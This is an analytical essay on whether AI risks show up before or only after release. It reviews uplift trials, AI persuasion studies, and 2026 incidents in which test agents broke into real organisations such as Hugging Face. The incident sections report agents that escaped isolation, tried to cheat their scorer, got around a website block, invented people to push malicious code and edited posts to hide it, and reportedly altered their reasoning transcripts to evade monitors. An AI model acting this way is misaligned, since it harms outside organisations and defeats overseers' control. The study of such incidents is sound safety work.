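The trial could easily have missed a real benefit from the models because there were so few successes. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, and the experts and experienced forecasters they surveyed had predicted 12% and 27%. Doubling the odds of success would raise the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12.4%, and Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

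The researchers therefore looked for weaker signs of help. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked, more people reached the step in the model arm than in the control arm. After seeing the results, they also combined the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible interval, the range that has a 95% probability of containing the true value under their statistical model, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may have slightly reduced people's chances of success or more than doubled them, but a modest benefit is most plausible.

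Both biology trials involved human users and models from roughly the same generation, but differed most in the kind of work. The ratios are not directly comparable, but the models clearly helped people much more with problems on a computer than with laboratory work. Participants in both arms of the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful source, probably because it is easier to learn a manual skill by watching someone than by reading. The models also got some technical details wrong, and novices may not know enough to notice. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models lost some confidence in them, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped.

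This trial supplies part of what Narayanan and Kapoor found missing from OpenAI's earlier study, which included no practical work. It still leaves out some steps an attacker would have to take, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so a real project would be harder. But an attacker might also work for longer than eight weeks or start with more training.

The result cannot show how much the models of 2026 would help the same people. Newer models may make fewer technical errors, and users are becoming more practised at getting help from them, whereas two in five people in the trial's model arm never uploaded a picture for a model to look at. Hong and colleagues say that their figures may not be suitable as an estimate of the worst case. A company therefore could not use the 5.2% as evidence that its latest model is safe.

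### Persuasion

Researchers can test a model's knowledge of biology without volunteers, though the score may mislead them. They can hardly test persuasion without volunteers, because a message is persuasive only if it changes what somebody thinks or does. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people to find out whether AI persuades better than skilled humans.

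In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a human or an AI, and rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The strongest human persuaders were 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, had paid time to prepare, and could win up to £1,000. They shifted opinion 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and the AI systems shifted it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

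The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. This did not significantly improve their results. But when the AI had to write messages as short as a debater's, at a debater's speed, it did no better than the debaters who had practised. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation without these limits and about 12 with them. People seemed largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and the two kinds were about equally persuasive.

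The fourth experiment measured behaviour. After a conversation with an AI or a professional fundraiser, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The fundraisers increased donations by about 7p per person and the AI by about 21p, compared with a conversation about something else. The trial confirmed a risk that people had mostly feared or dismissed without evidence, and did so with a large sample and real, if small, amounts of money.

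The study also gave some reasons for less concern. In September 2026, the researchers contacted the participants again, five to ten months after the conversation. Among those who answered the policy questions, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on donations. The participants were also volunteers on a paid survey site who typically spent 14 minutes on a political conversation, which most people would not do with a stranger who messaged them. But they had only a few such conversations, and some people talk to a chatbot every day. Hackenburg and colleagues say researchers still need to test whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it.

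### Tests without users err in both directions

In the medical trial and in the biology laboratory, people got less out of the models than the models' own scores had suggested. Testing without users therefore understated the risk to patients, who are in danger when a model fails to help them. But it probably overstated how dangerous an amateur with a chatbot was in 2025, because the threat to the public comes from a model that succeeds in helping an attacker.

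Evaluations can therefore overstate or understate the risk in real-world use, so a developer cannot correct them by adding a safety margin to every score. It has to work out whether the harm comes from the model's competence or from its failures, and then how users are likely to affect either.

Zhang and colleagues found that people using models did worse than the models alone on most tests, but not all. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49% and novices with models 25%. On a very difficult general exam, however, novices with models scored 28% and the best model alone 21%. This exception is somewhat suspect, because a few participants found questions from the exam posted online. But a person could plausibly add something by comparing several models' answers or noticing that one makes no sense. If so, a test of the model alone would underestimate what an attacker could do with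 it.

These trials give some support to the view that only the study of use reveals risk, because tests of models alone could not have shown how much accuracy fell when users made the decision. But a developer can run such a trial with volunteers before release, like the field tests that Schwartz and colleagues recommend.

### Cost, delay and dangerous subjects

Developers seldom run large trials with human users before release. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic ran trials with novices in its own evaluations of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4, and that the results contributed to its decision to put Claude Opus 4 in a stricter safety category. They also say that earlier studies of this kind had extremely small samples of perhaps eight or ten people. The large trials by Hong and Hackenburg used models that the public already had.

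Small samples are common in this field. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, lists earlier trials with 8, 10, 57 and 100 participants, and one with 15 teams. At Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, ran a pilot with ten employees who had never worked in a laboratory. Three of the five with ChatGPT completed the task at the first attempt, and one of the five without it. If ChatGPT made no difference and four of the ten were going to succeed anyway, the chance that at least three of the four would land in the ChatGPT arm is

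(10 × 5 + 5 × 1) / 210 ≈ 26%.

That is not enough to draw a conclusion about ChatGPT. The researchers learned more by watching volunteers use an earlier version of the system, which could see and speak. It kept telling them to press a red button on equipment that had none. A written test would probably have missed this mistake, which can waste a novice's afternoon.

Larger trials quickly become expensive. A common approximation for the number of people needed in each arm is

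n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with the model. It gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level of significance. For an increase from 6.6% to 12.4%, n is about 400. Hong and colleagues would have needed some 800 people, more than five times as many as they had, each in a laboratory for eight weeks.

Delay is as serious a problem as money. Romero-Severson and colleagues estimate that such a trial takes weeks to months, and conclude that nobody can run one for every new release. In Hong and colleagues' trial, participants received the last new model, Claude Opus 4.1, four days before the trial ended, and the results came out six months later. By then the results mainly showed what older models had done.

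Two groups have proposed ways to rely on fewer trials. Romero-Severson and colleagues propose running a few large trials to find out exactly where models help people, then turning those points into cheap tests that developers can repeat on every model. Raman and colleagues suggest starting with a benchmark, then checking its task assumptions against a small number of real conversations, and saving trials for the most important outcome assumptions that earlier research hasn't settled. Both proposals seem sensible, but neither group has shown that its method works. A cheap test that matches people's results with this year's models might stop doing so when the models or their users change, so someone would have to repeat the large trial periodically.

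Dangerous uses are hard to test even with enough money. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, points out that researchers cannot recruit terrorists. They have to decide which characteristics of a terrorist matter and look for those in ordinary volunteers. Some organisations use their own staff, but people who work at an AI company may be much better with technology than most attackers.

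Researchers also can't ask volunteers to make anything that could hurt them or others. The Los Alamos team chose a harmless task that required similar skills, kept the volunteers under observation, and had an ethics board review the plan. Hong and colleagues also had an ethics board review their plan, and asked a panel of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security whether publication would be dangerous. Two of the trial's funders, one of them an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, each had a representative on that panel. Hackenburg and colleagues, who studied persuasion, released only 24 example conversations, partly because the rest contain personal information and partly because someone could use them to train a more persuasive AI.

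These precautions are reasonable, but they weaken the evidence. A harmless task may be easier or harder than the dangerous one it replaces, and outsiders cannot fully check results when most of the records are secret. The more harm a use could do, the less closely a trial can imitate it, so trials are easier to trust for everyday uses such as medical advice than for weapons.

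## Incidents during testing and internal use

The volunteers in those trials had agreed to take part. In 2026, AI models being tested broke into the computer systems of organisations that had not agreed, and several of those organisations did not notice. These incidents can be used to check METR's 2025 argument that a model can endanger outsiders before release.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

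In July, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to a research model that the company never meant to release.

OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and offline, but they exploited flaws in the company's systems to get around both restrictions and began leaving each other messages on a shared server. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages, with 700 agents taking part in the attack on Hugging Face. They ran code on dozens of the company's servers and obtained credentials for its messaging platform and a limited amount of private data. Some agents read the messages and refused to join in.

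The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, writes that they found a way to cheat on every task within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it. OpenAI says its scorer never ran the check the agents were trying to get past, so the extra work could not have raised their scores. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". His remark is a reason not to call the attack malicious, but the damage to Hugging Face was the same either way.

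Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, then announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's security alarm went off three days later. Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

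OpenAI could have known about the danger well before the attack on Hugging Face. Agents first messaged each other on 12 May, during a training run, and later that month one of the company's teams noticed both the messages and forbidden internet access. The managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not realise what the messages meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. This counts against the claim that people can detect risk only in public use, because OpenAI's staff had seen the dangerous behaviour about six weeks before the attack. They did not act on it, but the company later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results.

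Much of the public evidence comes from OpenAI itself. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) records that two people from METR and one from Redwood Research also investigated on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. The investigators concentrated on one week in July, which OpenAI had chosen. noze adds that 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed, so the agents' records are not entirely reliable.

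### Three developers and one testing company

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation. The six runs involved three organisations, and the earliest incidents dated from April.

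The tests used environments from an outside company, Irregular. Each test gave Claude a fictional target and a piece of secret information to retrieve. Anthropic told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, it did have access.

In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database and obtained several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials taken from that system to go further into the company's systems. An unreleased research model broke into the third organisation after scanning about 9,000 possible targets.

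The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 reasoned early on that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. The research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic thinks newer models may behave better in this respect, but warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

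Mythos 5 mistook the real world for a test, the reverse of evaluation awareness, and behaved worse as a result. If developers make tests more realistic, a model may have more reason to suspect that a real system is a test.

Anthropic suspended its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious records, and contacted the three organisations four days later. It managed to reach two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

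In August, Meta disclosed a similar case, in which one of its models hacked another company during another test by Irregular. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) traces the hack to a configuration error that gave the model internet access. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and cites a source who says it changed the other company's internal systems. According to OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026), a machine-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, no damage occurred. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*, reports that Meta promised a full account once it had all the facts.

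Google's Gemini had broken into three companies in May, also in a test run by Irregular. Sabin (2026) explains in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that the fictional target shared its name with a real company, as in one of Anthropic's tests. The model stopped when it identified the companies as real, but it was already inside their systems. Irregular says it told all the developers concerned in late July. Google contacted the companies and worked with Irregular on changes to its tests, but confirmed the incidents publicly only in September, after a newspaper reported them.

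Irregular told Sabin that the same security problems caused Google's incident and the others. The cases at Anthropic, Meta and Google are therefore not independent evidence of how easily models get out of tests, but they do show that models from three developers would attack real companies when one contractor's mistake made it possible.

### A test with the internet switched on

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute wanted to measure what a capable attacker could do with a model, so it also switched off the developers' cyber filters. AISI ran two simulated hacking challenges 122 times with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test.

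Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, and most came from one sustained effort to get malicious code into a public software project. An agent invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance kept the actions from succeeding.

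AISI's agents began acting outside their permitted limits on 25 July, four days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving the institute's systems and stopped the runs within about an hour. The institute then informed GitHub, which hosts the project, and others affected. AISI admits that it did not reconsider open internet access quickly enough as models improved.

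The institute still doesn't know how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. Some of the instructions were faulty and implied that the challenge couldn't be solved within the rules. That may have encouraged the agents to break the rules, but in some runs they did so even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

### An agent looking for health statistics

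In all these tests, somebody had asked the model to hack something, which makes it less surprising that it did. An incident in Australia is harder to explain this way. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reports that OpenAI was training models to answer questions about Australian health data and government spending. One agent requested information from a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system. When the site blocked the request, the agent got around the restriction and opened files that were not public. Officials said that the site held only aggregate statistics, not patients' records.

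The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) describes the model as unreleased and reports that, according to OpenAI, the breach happened during an evaluation, not during training. Either way, the agent was not working for a customer. The breach happened on 18 June. OpenAI discovered it in August while reviewing old records, and told the government on 10 September by emailing a public address. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary inquiry in October. He also agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not sent the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

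This incident did much less harm than the attack on Hugging Face. But it is probably a better guide to ordinary use than an agent's failure on an almost impossible hacking test, because customers give agents tasks like looking up statistics every day.

### When does a test become deployment?

If deployment means release to outside users, these cases refute the claim that risk exists only in deployment. The research model that led the attack on Hugging Face was never going to have outside users, but Hugging Face still had to deal with the attack.

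Someone who believes AI risks appear only in real-world use can reply that these were no longer laboratory tests. In a laboratory, an agent's mistakes affect only invented companies. Once the agent can reach real servers, its actions have the same effects during a test as they would if a customer were using it. On this view, the incidents confirm that AI is dangerous only when people let it act in the real world.

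This view has considerable merit. Suppose the invented chatbot company is testing a version that can manage prescriptions and connects it to a real pharmacy by mistake. A simulated patient complains about his tablets, the chatbot cancels the prescription, and a real man with the same name goes without his medicine and becomes ill. He has been harmed outside the laboratory, even though no customer has used the chatbot.

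The reply fits AISI's test best, because AISI chose to connect its agents to the internet. At Anthropic, Meta and Google, the connection was a mistake. Sabin's source says that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on how to run the tests, so the people responsible may have had different ideas about what the models could reach. At OpenAI, nobody connected the agents to the internet. If these tests count as deployment, then a company can deploy a model without deciding to, or even knowing that it has.

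The reply also explains the harm better than it explains the risk. OpenAI's agents had not affected Hugging Face before they regained internet access on 8 July. But the model could already find a way out, and OpenAI was about to give it tasks it might be unable to solve. Harm was possible and, in hindsight, fairly likely. The risk therefore existed while the agents were still offline, just as the risk from the hypothetical chatbot existed the evening before its release.

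The remaining disagreement is largely about what to call deployment, but the definition has practical consequences. Bengio and colleagues already count a developer's internal use as deployment. A law that imposed duties only at public release would never apply to a research model that stays inside the company. A law that treated every test with a live connection as deployment would cover such a model, but it would also require assessment before those tests. It would apply even to a public body like AISI, which runs them to find risks. Whichever definition lawmakers choose, someone has to check what a model can reach before the first test. METR and Korzekwa recommend something close to this, and people who think risk arises in use could accept it without giving up their view.

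### How often this happens

Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 are about one in 23,500. AISI's ten out of 122 are about one in 12, a rate nearly 2,000 times as high. AISI's figure comes from two difficult challenges with open internet access and the filters off, while Anthropic's covers all the test runs in which Claude could have got online, so neither is an estimate for ordinary use.

AISI's figures for individual models are also uncertain. Its agents went out of bounds in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and in one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. If the GPT-5.6 Sol runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would be about 0.1% to 15%. The Mythos 5 runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

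Nobody knows how many such incidents other developers have had, because disclosure is voluntary. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google saw no need to announce its incidents because its safety checks had worked as intended. Anthropic might not have looked for its own incidents without OpenAI's announcement, and it has since reported a fourth. Victims can't report intrusions they don't notice. A developer that reports no incidents may have had none or may not have searched its records.

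The published cases appear to be a small part of the total. Information Age reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of security incidents involving agents that did things nobody intended, though that count doesn't show how serious each incident was. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies and wants developers to log them systematically. The Australian government is considering mandatory reporting, which OpenAI says it would welcome. Even with mandatory reporting, nobody could calculate an incident rate unless developers also reported how many runs they had searched and how thoroughly.

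### Would released models do the same?

The developers deliberately ran the hacking tests without some of the protections in the models their customers use, because a filter that blocks hacking would hide how well a model can hack. OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement on the Hugging Face attack that it had "intentionally not enabled" its safeguards for this reason.

Anthropic says the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked the behaviour it found. OpenAI reran the kind of test that led to the attack. It reports that models' tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the software and instructions used in ChatGPT. It also says its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

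These results suggest that the incidents are weak evidence of how often customers using a chatbot would see such behaviour. They also support the argument that risk depends on the surrounding system as well as the model. But both companies are judging their own safeguards after the incidents, when they know what to look for, and outsiders have not confirmed the results.

A hundredfold reduction may also be too little if release increases use more than a hundredfold. Most customers' tasks are much less likely than a hacking test to prompt a break-in, so break-ins might still be very rare, but nobody has measured how often they happen. AISI says there is no clear indication of similar activity outside testing, which is mildly reassuring, though the victims in several of these cases had noticed nothing either.

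### Missing safeguards and changes to testing

Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at the think tank GovAI, complained at a briefing in Washington on 29 September that safeguards were missing inside the companies, a serious problem if those safeguards work as well as the developers say. In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), published in October, Chan says that models inside the laboratories have not necessarily had much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". He thought this may have contributed to some of the recent incidents, but didn't say which ones.

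Chan also suspects that the evaluations companies publish before a release don't represent where the model has been used. If so, evaluations fail to match use inside the company as well as use by the public. A system card that describes a model with its filters on reveals little about how the same model behaves when the developer's staff use it without them.

OpenAI has since quarantined the research model and paused some of its training. The company now isolates risky work more strictly from the internet and requires monitoring of the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in training or evaluations. After the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

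OpenAI is also training models to stop or ask for help when a task seems impossible. The hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. AISI reached a similar conclusion and now checks that its challenges have a legitimate solution. It will also require a reason for every decision to allow internet access, and monitor tests while they run. Anthropic plans to monitor its test records continuously and check its contractors more rigorously. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), another machine-generated entry, adds that Anthropic temporarily halted training.

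Most of these precautions seem overdue. Katie Moussouris, whose company helps others manage software vulnerabilities, told Osmonbekov she was surprised that the developers had not been monitoring such tests in real time. It is less clear whether the changes are sufficient. OpenAI had already repaired the shared server once, in early July, and its agents were back online within days. Gioino reports that OpenAI disclosed another escape in late September and paused training again.

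The new monitoring also depends heavily on AI, because people cannot read so many records. Chan called the AI tools that investigators used to review the agents' records "super, super unreliable". Manning said the agents in the Hugging Face incident had tried to cover their tracks and alter the transcripts of their reasoning. OpenAI's monitors also read that reasoning, so an agent that learned to falsify it could evade the main new safeguard.

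## Harms observed after release

When a product hurts somebody after release, it is tempting to conclude that only real use could have revealed the danger. Whether that follows depends on what people knew beforehand and what the developer did about it. Such harms fall into three groups:

- Missed harms: the developer knew of the risk and tested for it, but the tests did not reveal it.
- Neglected harms: people knew of the risk, but the developer did not test for it or overruled a warning.
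- Unforeseen harms: nobody had thought of the risk.

A harm directly supports the view that some risks cannot be identified before release only if nobody foresaw it. If testers looked for a harm and missed it, those particular tests were too weak. If the developer skipped the test or ignored what its testers said, the harm shows very little about the limits of testing. Even when nobody foresaw a harm, someone might have with more time or different colleagues.

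How we classify a harm depends on how precisely we describe it. The invented chatbot company knew that a chatbot could endanger people in distress and tested for that, so the man's illness looks like a missed harm. But researchers also knew that chatbots tend to agree with their users, and the company never tested for that, so the harm looks neglected. Surely nobody predicted that this particular man would complain about his tablets for six weeks. A reasonable rule is to describe the harm in just enough detail for someone to design a test. "The chatbot agrees with people who want to stop their medicine" is detailed enough, so by this rule the company neglected the risk.

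### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

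OpenAI traces this to training, in which a model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. The company had added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 90% of the total, the honest answer gets

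0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77,

and the flattering one gets 0.63. If the main signal counts for only 60%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. Both signals still score each answer exactly as before, so checking them separately would not reveal the problem.

Training may not have been the only cause. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites an OpenAI model designer who said the update launched with a system message (standing instructions to the model) that had unintended effects.

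Before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, its automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its published rules for its models discourage it, but none of its release tests measured it. Managers weighed the testers' impressions against the good results and released the update. OpenAI has since said this was "the wrong call".

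The harm was therefore neglected in both senses, although the warning was vague. The case also complicates the view that only use reveals risk. The A/B test was real use by customers, but its results were misleading because people often like answers that flatter them. The company's own testers came closer to the truth. But the problem became clear within two days of monitoring the full release, including users' feedback, so wider use did reveal something that the small trial had not.

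OpenAI says people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, which made flattery more dangerous. This is closer to an unforeseen harm, but the company could have learned of the change before the update by studying how people used the previous version.

OpenAI said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to let concerns about a model's honesty, reliability or personality block a release even when the measurements look good, and to announce even small updates. In some cases, it planned to add a trial phase with volunteers. These changes address the failure fairly directly, but a developer can still misjudge a risk it tests for. For example, OpenAI later forecast how often GPT-5.4 would encourage emotional reliance, and the actual rate was three times the forecast.

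The company's account describes the model's behaviour but gives no figure for how many people were harmed, so the update is better evidence that a hazard reached the public than of how much harm it caused.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

The damage is much plainer in the case of Grok, the chatbot made by xAI, a sister company of the social network X. Around the new year of 2026, users had it turn ordinary photographs of real people, including children, into sexual images. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) sets out how this came about. (PIPEDA is Canada's privacy law for businesses.)

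From spring 2025, X users could ask the @Grok account to edit a picture. In July, xAI introduced a model called Grok Imagine, which was better at preserving the face in the original photograph. On 23 and 24 December, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures of other users. In the following days, according to X and xAI, "adversarial users" got around the safeguards with innocent-looking words such as "paint" and "floss". The companies began investigating on 28 December.

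Nobody knows exactly how many sexualised images Grok produced. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated about 3 million between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 showing children. News reports gave 1.8 million for roughly the same period. The privacy commissioner's office took no position on the number but concluded that such images were present, and the companies did not deny it.

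The risk of nonconsensual sexual images was well known. Narayanan and Kapoor noted in March 2024 that many developers already refused all requests for nudes. Yet xAI did not complete a privacy impact assessment for Grok Imagine until March 2026, eight months after launch, as Mondaq's *What The OPC’s Grok Decision Means For Your Organization* explains. The investigators found that the assessment did not accurately reflect the risks. EU law also requires X to assess the risks of its services every year. Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026) says that none of X's three reports mentioned Grok as a risk, and that one rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item".

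The harm therefore belongs mainly in the neglected group. X and xAI might prefer to call it missed, since users circumvented their safeguards. That description would have some merit if xAI had tested those safeguards against attempts to undress people in photographs. The users' exact words, such as "floss", may well have surprised the company, but a tester would not have needed to predict them, because ordinary red-teaming includes trying many wordings on a photograph of a clothed person.

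The companies also told the investigators that "users bear primary responsibility for the content that they generate". This resembles the argument that misuse depends on the user and not the model. The privacy commissioner's office replied that the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it commercially. There is some support for both points in the history. Grok Imagine had been available for five months before the surge, which came soon after the new button gave users easy access to other people's photographs. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the product's design made the same model much more dangerous. But xAI chose that design and could have tested it before release.

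X and xAI disagreed with the Canadian findings and said they were taking all reasonable steps. They refused to suspend the image generator but agreed to quarterly reports and independent audits. In BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes*, the commissioner complains that the safeguards "should've been put in place at the outset".

European regulators have been slower to reach conclusions. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced an investigation in January into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok. Vergnolle was still awaiting the outcome in December. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, has gathered its evidence but has not yet said whether it thinks X broke the law.

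### A sepsis alarm that missed most cases

Harms that assessment before release missed are easier to find in older, simpler AI. One example is the sepsis tool that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, made by Epic, an American company that makes hospital record systems. Epic had tested the tool's accuracy, and hundreds of hospitals used it.

In 2021, Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent evaluation of the tool, based on 38,455 hospital stays. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of them, and the tool failed to flag 1,709 (67%) of those. It raised an alarm in 6,971 stays, but only about one in eight of these involved sepsis. Doctors therefore had to deal with many false alarms and still could not assume that a patient without an alarm was free of sepsis.

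The Michigan researchers also calculated the chance that the tool would score a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would give 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

The study shows that a developer's test results may not hold in another hospital. But the researchers found the problem by running the tool on existing patient records, and a hospital could do the same before the alarms influence treatment.

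### AI advice in sixteen Kenyan clinics

Unlike a sepsis alarm, which gives one score, a language model can advise a clinician on almost anything. Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi, built a language model into its patient records in early 2024 and was using GPT-4o by July. Its clinical officers, who can diagnose and prescribe independently after a three-year diploma, could press a button to send their notes to the model for comments. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had a panel of Kenyan doctors review 1,469 of these consultations from July to September 2024.

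The advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, but the doctors judged that it contained an actively harmful recommendation in 115 consultations, or 7.8% (95% confidence interval 6.5 to 9.3). The most common fault was an unsuitable medicine. Clinical officers adopted the harmful advice in 67 of the 115 consultations (58%), fully in 25 and partly in 42. Follow-up reviews found that no patient had suffered as a result.

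Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, conclude from these figures that high average performance hid "tail harm", meaning harm in a small share of cases. They are right that a reader who saw only the 99% would miss the 7.8%. But the study found dangerous advice and no injured patients. *From model failure to system harm* uses the same clinics to argue that researchers should record a model's output, the clinician's response and the patient's outcome separately. In this dispute's terms, the output is the hazard, and any harm would appear in the patient's outcome. The absence of injuries is only mildly reassuring because, by the 3/n rule, zero bad outcomes in 67 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4.5%.

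The clinical officers seemed to follow bad advice more readily than good. They acted on 58% of the harmful recommendations but only 22% of the advice that could have removed a danger from their notes. Inertia may explain part of this gap. Agweyu and colleagues audited the most serious cases and found that most involved omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong treatment that the officer had already written down. An officer could "adopt" such advice by changing nothing. The officers changed nothing in 62% of all consultations, a habit that would also lead them to ignore good advice. The doctors' judgments also varied, and one reviewer accounted for 10 of the 37 most serious cases.

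Penda Health had tested the tool locally and warned staff that it could make errors, so if a patient had been harmed, it would probably have counted as a missed harm. Some mistakes came from unfamiliarity with the setting. The model treated a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, though it can be normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. It also interpreted "FGC", short for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. A test written in another country could easily miss such errors, but a Nairobi doctor could have found them by trying the model on old records.

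The record review had no comparison group, so it could not show whether the tool made patients do better or worse. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in the same clinics. The trial divided 103 clinical officers into two groups and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of the patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of the others.

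After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial did not establish a benefit. The adjustment matters because the groups differed greatly in size at some clinics. At one, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the model and 401 saw one without it.

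Independent reviewers found no serious injury that the model had caused. With 4,693 patients in the model group, the 3/n rule means the true rate could still be as high as about one injury in 1,560. At that rate, there would be about 50 injuries in the 78,366 consultations the clinics had during the three months covered by the earlier study. According to the trial report, the trial could not detect rare harms, and more than 100,000 patients would be needed to detect modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions. Even careful observation of real patients can therefore fail to show whether a serious risk exists.

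### Slow harms and collective harms

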